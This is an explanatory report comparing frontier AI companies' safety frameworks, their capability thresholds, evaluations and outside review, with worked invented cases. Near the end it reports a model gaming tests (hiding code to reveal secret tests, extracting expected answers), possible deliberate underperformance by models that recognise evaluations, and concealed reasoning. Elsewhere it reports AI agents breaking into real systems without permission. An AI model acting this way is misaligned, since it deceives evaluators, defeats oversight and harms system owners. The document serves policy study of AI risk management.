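# Common Safety Frameworks for Frontier AI and the Content of a US Federal Law

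## What is a frontier safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and what it will do if it finds them. Severe dangers are those that could cause harm on the scale of mass death or enormous economic loss, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, automates attacks on a power grid, or copies itself beyond its developer's control. Companies mostly deal with other harms, such as chatbots inventing facts or insulting users, outside these frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models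 for dangerous abilities, and it largely came up with the idea of such frameworks.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes over time, so US laws and bills usually define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training produces the model's *weights*, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

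### The if-then structure

The core of a framework is a conditional promise: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave this general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as security for its weights and filters on what users can ask.

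The conditional form is politically attractive because people can sign the promise whether they expect dangerous models next year or never. A sceptic thinks he is agreeing to little more than some tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made this argument early on, with the crucial condition that the evaluations must be accurate. If a test misses the dangerous ability, the promised response is never triggered.

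The reasoning begins with a *threat model*, a plausible path from an AI model's abilities to a catastrophe. It covers who the attacker is, what stops them today, and whether the AI model would remove that obstacle. METR found that the most common threat models in the twelve frameworks were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development.

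The developer uses the threat model to set a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers often state it in terms of *uplift*, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it. The first of these policies, Anthropic (2023), measured uplift against a baseline of what search engines and textbooks already offered. It excluded other companies' models from the baseline on the ground that a rival's dangerous model does not excuse one's own. A developer could instead base the threshold on an amount of computing power or a probability of disaster. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, defends capability thresholds for biological risks on the ground that computing power is a poorer guide to danger and that risk, though it is what matters,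 is harder to measure.

The next part is the *evaluation*, a test of whether the model has crossed the line. The ideal experiment for a weapons threshold would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, and see whether they produced and released a weapon. Nobody will run that experiment, so Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes three substitutes, from most to least realistic. Researchers can have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, and learn at which steps the advice helps. Most often, at least in 2024, they asked the model questions. Testers deliberately make these questions easier than the real task, so a model that fails probably cannot do the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Once models pass routinely, the questions no longer help determine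 whether a model has crossed the line.

Test results can also understate a model's abilities. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score zero on them even if it is capable of answering them. Testers therefore use *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability by removing refusals, supplying tools and improving prompts. They may still miss some abilities. In the framework that METR excerpted in December 2025, OpenAI treated any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real-world use. A prudent developer therefore leaves a margin by acting when test results are near the threshold.

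If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards it promised. Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one. Refusal training, monitoring and access limits protect against malicious users, but not against someone who steals the model's weights, because the thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The weights therefore need separate protection.

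Finally, the developer decides whether to keep training the model, put it to *internal use* (use inside the company, before or without release), offer it to customers, or wait. Internal use is considered separately because employees can misuse a model, and because a sufficiently autonomous one might escape while its developer is still working with it. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied these choices to two capability levels. At "High", the company had to have adequate safeguards before it released a model. At "Critical", it also needed them during development, and had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard. OpenAI's chief executive or their designee made the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept.

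### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkspur is training a model called L3. Larkspur's threat model concerns a biology graduate who has some money and a year to spare and wants to kill people, but who would fail in the laboratory today because nobody is there to tell him what went wrong. Larkspur therefore sets its threshold for a dangerous model at the ability to give him that advice. Before any testing, it writes down that it will treat the threshold as reached if L3 at least doubles the share of novices who complete a set of harmless but comparable laboratory tasks.

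Larkspur first gives L3 a written test on faulty laboratory procedures. The company's previous model scored lower than biology students, so Larkspur tested it no further. L3 scores higher than the students, so Larkspur pays for the trial. Of the sixty volunteers, thirty have the internet and thirty have the internet plus a version of L3 without its refusals. Five people finish the tasks without L3 (17 per cent) and thirteen finish with it (43 per cent), which is well over double the success rate.

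Larkspur must now protect the weights from criminal groups and release L3 only with safeguards that stop a determined user from extracting weapons advice. The weights are already on an isolated network, and outside testers fail to reach them. The filters on users' requests are weaker, and a hired team gets around them in two days. Larkspur therefore holds back the release, but it continues training and lets a small group of vetted staff use L3 under monitoring. Some months later, the same team spends four weeks trying to get around new filters and fails, so Larkspur puts L3 on sale.

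Almost everything in this story depended on choices that Larkspur made alone. If it had set the threshold at a tripling of the success rate, L3 would have stayed below it on the same data. If it had given the comparison group a rival's chatbot, it might have found no uplift. If it had protected the weights less well, it would also have had to stop training.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023, and the researcher Paul Christiano contributed much of the intellectual content. METR wanted a developer to state which AI abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, what those protections were, how it would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could tell that it was keeping its commitments.

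Anthropic put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023. It defined a series of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at the second level. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build more capable models before it could follow the safety procedures for them. It acknowledged that, unlike the pathogens that require the strictest laboratories, the models for the higher levels did not yet exist, and it left those levels to be defined later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own detailed policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared with Anthropic's.

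METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough, and it warned that they might backfire because cautious developers would slow down while careless ones carried on. It therefore proposed an exception. A developer could continue in some scenarios if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other means of preventing it, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

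The idea became an international commitment at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, as well as American companies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below those thresholds.

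The companies did not agree on common thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as preserved in AGORA, let each company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or other relevant factors, but required it to explain its choice and give examples. The commitments in effect standardised the topics a framework should cover and left the content to each company.

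Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR compared the twelve frameworks that existed in March 2025, and it still counted twelve in December. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without a framework.

Some governments now require such a document. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to report on the risks of internal use. In the European Union, a company that signs the code of practice under the AI Act must give the regulator a framework. The United States had no equivalent federal law in late November 2026. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress, none of them enacted.

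### Alike, and good enough

Consistency became urgent in 2026, when models began to reach the companies' upper thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity ("Path to Astra"). Agents under test had also got into real systems without permission. By November, rogue agents had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in mid-September it was working with the other two companies on a common standards body.

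People who call for consistency tend to mix two questions. One is whether the frameworks can cover the same dangers and use the same thresholds and tests. The other is whether a company that followed its framework exactly would keep the risk acceptably low. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, makes both criticisms. It says that AI has no common scale like the one used to classify nuclear facilities by hazard, and that companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough.

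Measuring companies by a common standard would not by itself make their protections sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. So if all twelve companies adopted one another's best practices, they would triple the median but still miss nearly half of the standard.

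The standard is open to doubt, because nuclear engineers have had decades to settle their methods and AI developers only a few years. Stelling and colleagues also concede that much of their scoring rests on judgement, and they scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. Their finding on risk tolerance is harder to dismiss. No company reached even 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) notes in a footnote that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Without an agreed level, nobody can show that a framework is good enough, however closely it resembles those of other companies.

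Frameworks also don't have to be completely uniform to be adequate. A company that sells only to a few vetted laboratories may need different safeguards from one that serves the public, and both may achieve the same low risk. Uniformity can also reduce safety. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released, a comparison Anthropic ruled out in 2023. If each company uses the others as its baseline, they can all relax their standards together and still be consistent with one another.

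## How far do the labs' frameworks already agree?

The frameworks agree fairly well on which subjects a company should address, but much less on what it must do about them. In December 2025 METR compared the twelve published frameworks on nine common elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for models in use, a system of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven, all except Naver of South Korea, described security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and nine gave some timetable for evaluations. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they intended to bring out a model's full abilities in testing.

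Six companies covered all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian company, covered four, and its framework deals largely with more ordinary harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The frameworks agree less on promises that might force a company to give up a product. All the companies described safeguards, but Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver gave no condition under which they would stop developing a model. The gap in elicitation may matter just as much, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full capabilities may never trigger the other promises.

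### The same heading, different duties

METR's counts show whether a company has addressed a subject, but not how strictly it has bound itself. xAI and Microsoft are both among the nine companies with capability thresholds. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, and its framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative because it thinks the assessment of these risks is too immature for anything more rigid. Both companies would comply with a law that merely required "capability thresholds".

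The word "critical" is particularly confusing because the labs define it differently. A report that a model has reached a critical level means little unless the reader knows which lab's definition applies. OpenAI uses the word for the higher of its two levels, which it reserves for unprecedented dangers. Microsoft uses it for the highest of four levels, but a model can reach that level by making a known weapon much easier for an unskilled person to build, which OpenAI would probably class as High. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Meta calls a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and promises to stop developing such a model if it cannot mitigate the risk.

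Two companies can use the same term and accept the same duty but still differ in how sure they must be that their safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment. Larkspur, the invented company, held back its model because a hired team broke the filters in two days, but another company with the same duty could have called those filters robust and started selling the model.

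### Which versions apply

METR's comparison is now partly out of date, because it used Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra two weeks later, it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

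OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. Anyone comparing companies therefore has to check that the documents are of the same kind.

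METR recorded the wording of Meta, xAI and Microsoft in December 2025, and those companies may have revised it since.

### Which risks they cover

All six companies cover biological weapons. Meta's framework, as of December 2025, covered only biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft's covered all of these, plus radiological and nuclear weapons and what it calls advanced autonomy, which includes the automation of AI research. xAI grouped the risks it covered under malicious use and loss of control.

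OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The document it wrote to address legal requirements also has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so even one company can have two lists of risks. Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In April 2026 the company combined its treatment of automated machine-learning research and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also added Tracked Capability Levels alongside its critical levels in some domains, according to an update to its announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

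Anthropic's framework now has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems with enough access and responsibility to carry out irreversible sabotage if misaligned. The fourth covers automated research. The framework has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, though METR listed both among the company's concerns under version 2.2 of the framework.

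These differences determine whether a test result has any consequences. A model that dramatically accelerated AI research would fall under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but Meta's December 2025 framework had no category for it.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change of the year, to the if-then promise itself. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that stronger ones were unnecessary. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original promise to pause.

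The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), splits this promise into what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises only the first. Its reason resembles METR's 2023 warning that careless developers would continue while cautious ones slowed down. Anthropic adds that a company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

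Anthropic's plans for itself differ greatly in places from its recommendations for the industry. For example, the threshold for novel weapons covers a model that could replace the scarce experts who are now the main obstacle to designing one. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, and to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. For the industry, it recommends protections that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably overcome, which would probably mean security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company that did only what Anthropic plans to do could therefore fall short of what Anthropic believes safety requires.

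Anthropic also stopped listing in advance the controls that future models will need. It now says a developer should make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. This approach is more flexible, but Anthropic admits that it makes companies harder to compare, because developers may have quite different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its preferred remedy is for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

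In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the remaining danger from its models and explaining why the benefits justify it. It must also keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grade its own progress toward them. The public can now learn more about what Anthropic is doing but has fewer fixed promises to hold it to.

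### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their safeguards to the conduct of other companies, but in different directions. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its requirements. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

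Anthropic's clauses mostly commit it to do more. They concern what it calls a highly capable model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

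These cases leave out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic then has no firm duty to wait, although it says it would strongly consider pausing. It may go ahead partly on the ground that its own models add little to an existing danger. If it does so when the danger from the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's public mission, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

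Other companies' frameworks also take rivals into account, but less explicitly. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures have their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" may also make rivals relevant, since Meta could argue that its model did not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already enabled it.

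These clauses all depend on facts about other companies' safeguards that are hard to see from outside. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its cases applies. Common tests and outside checks would supply some of that information, so greater consistency could make a few of these conditional promises meaningful in practice.

### Internal use, decisions and outside review

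OpenAI bases its rules for internal use on its two capability levels and requires security controls during development even at High. Anthropic relies more on disclosure. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review process before internal deployment.

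People inside each company make the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the threat models, and the chief executive has final authority. According to ConductAtlas, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomed the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard but called the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

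Anthropic provides for two kinds of outside check. About once a year, a third party carries out a compliance audit, which covers only whether the company followed its own main procedures. Outside experts may also review a Risk Report and say whether they agree with its reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

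A recent case shows how useful such a review can be and how much it depends on the company's cooperation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

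A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing normally grew ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) at the doubled rate.

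*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported METR's calculation that figures in the private August report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but it is unclear whether the firmest duties in Anthropic's policy now apply. Those duties, including mandatory outside review and the promise to delay when it is ahead, apply to a highly capable model, and a company that meets the threshold by forecast may not yet have one. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

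### One biological finding under four frameworks

Suppose that four companies each tested their own model and got the same result as Larkspur, with thirteen successes out of thirty using the model and five out of thirty using only the internet. Suppose also that all the volunteers had science degrees. Each company would compare the result with its threshold for help with biological weapons to find out what its framework requires. The wording below comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy and, for the other three companies, from the texts that METR excerpted in December 2025.

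| Company and level | Actor helped | Baseline for comparison | Severity of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat |
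| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | Someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education | None stated, though its Low level covers information already public | A known weapon |

The actors look similar across the frameworks, except that Google DeepMind classifies them by resources instead of education, so the same person might fall into different categories. The harms differ more. OpenAI and Microsoft ask whether the model helps with a known kind of weapon. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm the help would add. That also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do, which the laboratory trial doesn't measure.

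| Company | Level the finding would probably reach | What the company would then have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The non-novel weapons threshold, if the tasks stand for a weapon of catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve the protections it already has: filters, access controls, attack testing and security for the weights |
| OpenAI | High | Sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and have appropriate security controls during development |
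| Google DeepMind | Unclear until it estimates the added harm | If the model reaches the level, mitigate the risk and obtain internal approval of a safety case before broad release |
| Microsoft | High, or Critical if it regards the volunteers as low-skilled and the barriers as significantly lower | Choose mitigations and decide about deployment in the light of the level |

This finding could delay a release at OpenAI. Anthropic already has the required protections in place, so the finding would change little there. Staff at Google DeepMind would argue about the expected harm, and staff at Microsoft would argue about whether a science graduate has medium or low skill. The companies could reach different answers even if all of them were acting in good faith.

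The baseline can matter even more than the level. Suppose the comparison group had used a rival's chatbot instead of the internet alone and had done as well as the group with the new model. That result would not clear the model under OpenAI's wording, because nobody had such a chatbot in 2021, or under Google DeepMind's, because its baseline excludes generative AI. Under Microsoft's framework, someone might argue that the model only repeated what was already public. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it states no baseline for known weapons.

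Meta would apply a different test. One of its threat scenarios concerns small groups of low or moderate skill who can "consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. Meta would have to decide whether thirteen successes out of thirty counts as consistent, and whether its model uniquely enabled those successes, before it treated the risk as critical.

The companies differ more at their upper biological levels. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention if connected to the right equipment. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, that would need one of a few hundred leading specialists if it didn't have the model. The weapon must be capable of consequences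 at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model that helped a single expert design a highly dangerous but less destructive threat could therefore be Critical at OpenAI and below Anthropic's threshold. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure such abilities well enough to apply one threshold everywhere.

### The same exercise for cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in well-defended systems. OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards during Astra's development as well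 as before its release.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the same evidence about an Anthropic model would not by itself cross any threshold. Anthropic could still restrict the model's use for cyberattacks under its Usage Policy, and its recommendations for models that automate research cover catastrophic harm by any user, including a hacker. Microsoft would rate the model on its four-level scale for offensive cyber operations. Meta would stop development only if the model uniquely enabled a catastrophic attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk. xAI treats cyber weapons as a form of malicious use, to which it may apply its thresholds.

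These differences affect labs' costs. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent in computing overhead, which a competitor with an equally capable model can avoid if its own framework does not require the same monitoring.

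## Could every lab use the same danger thresholds?

Two labs could use the same threshold, word for word, and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Larkspur, the invented company, treats a model as dangerous if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks. Suppose a rival called Pennant adopts the same wording. It leaves six details unspecified, and the two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model if they differ on any one of them.

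The companies may be concerned about different actors. Larkspur worries about biology graduates. If Pennant recruits people with no lab experience, they may fail every task with or without the model, and no model will appear to help. The companies may also choose different baselines, such as the internet, a rival's chatbot or the tools available in 2021. And they may be trying to prevent different harms, and so choose different tasks as proxies for building the weapon.

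Even if Larkspur and Pennant agree on what the danger is, they may gather and read the evidence differently. Larkspur removes the model's refusals before the trial, while Pennant may give its volunteers the commercial version, so the companies may differ in how hard they try to elicit what their models can do. A trial gives a range of plausible results, and each company has to decide whether to use the middle of the range or one of its ends. Their safety margins may also differ. Pennant might act once its model reaches one and a half times the baseline, while Larkspur waits for double.

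Some of these problems remain even when a threshold includes a number. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. One threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, had a fairly precise number, but Anthropic did not indicate how it would measure the acceleration.

### A twofold rule and a real trial

An experiment shows how much these choices matter. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have only the internet and 77 to also have language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally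 block dangerous requests. The labs' association, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), against five without (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show much. If two more people had succeeded with the models and two fewer without them, the success rate would have been nearly twice as high with the models.

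Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis added after the trial. They estimated that language models multiply success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might reduce success by about a quarter or more than double it. The table applies a hypothetical rule that a model is dangerous if it at least doubles success.

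| Figure used for the rule | Value | Has the model doubled success? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio for the core tasks | 0.79 | No |
| Best estimate for a typical task | 1.4 | No |
| Lower end of the interval | 0.74 | No |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.62 | Possibly, so a cautious rule treats the threshold as met |

The choice of figure also changes how companies will want to test. If a model counts as dangerous only when the whole interval is above two, a company can clear almost any model with a small, sloppy trial, because such a trial gives a wide interval. If a model counts as dangerous whenever the upper end is above two, a small trial makes it harder to clear, so the company has a reason to pay for a bigger one. The upper end seems the better choice for a danger that could kill very large numbers of people.

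That choice requires large trials, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they observed, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

A different measure of harm could also have changed the result. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the people with language models reached 21 of them. A rule that counted partial progress would therefore make the models look more dangerous than one that counted only finished work. A more practised attacker might also get more out of the models than the participants did. Two in five participants never uploaded an image for a model to look at, and both groups named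 YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and tested the models of that time, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The trial is the best public evidence on novices in a real laboratory, but it cannot show that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

Anthropic's own trials came closer to a twofold increase, which the company had set in advance as its warning line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and help from Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The trials were small and the figures were reported without uncertainty intervals, so it is unclear whether the true effect of Opus 4.5 was below the line.

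### When the scoring decides

Software tests need no volunteers and a lab can repeat them many times, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

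METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. That interval was so wide because METR had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks. If the labs had agreed on a danger threshold of 100 hours, Sol would be well below it if cheating counted as failure and well above it if cheating counted as success. If the cheating attempts were discarded, the best estimate would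 be below the threshold and the upper end of the interval above it, so the result would depend on which of the two the labs used.

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement was sensible, but an assessor who read the trend differently could have disagreed.

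The right way to score cheating depends on the danger being tested. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the research, but it has shown some skill at accessing what its testers meant to hide, which is relevant to a threshold for cyberattacks. A common protocol would have to choose the scoring for each danger before the test began. It would also have to fix the instructions given to the model, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

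### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave better in a test than with customers, or do worse at a dangerous task than it could, either of which would make it look safer than it is. METR saw substantial evaluation awareness in Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment.

The problem may already have affected a biological result. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful in its trial than the older Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the newer model may have recognised the trial and underperformed, though chance could equally explain such a small difference. Elicitation, which uses better tools and prompts to bring out a model's abilities, may not help much if the model is deliberately underperforming.

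Testers can look for signs of holding back in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning and credited OpenAI with not training the model on that reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. If Pennant trained its model to produce innocent-looking reasoning and Larkspur did not, testers would learn less about Pennant's model from the same test. Two labs that want comparable results may therefore have to agree on some training methods as well as on the test.

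METR found Sol's bad behaviour fairly obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. A later model that behaved much better might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot determine whether it has by testing the model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

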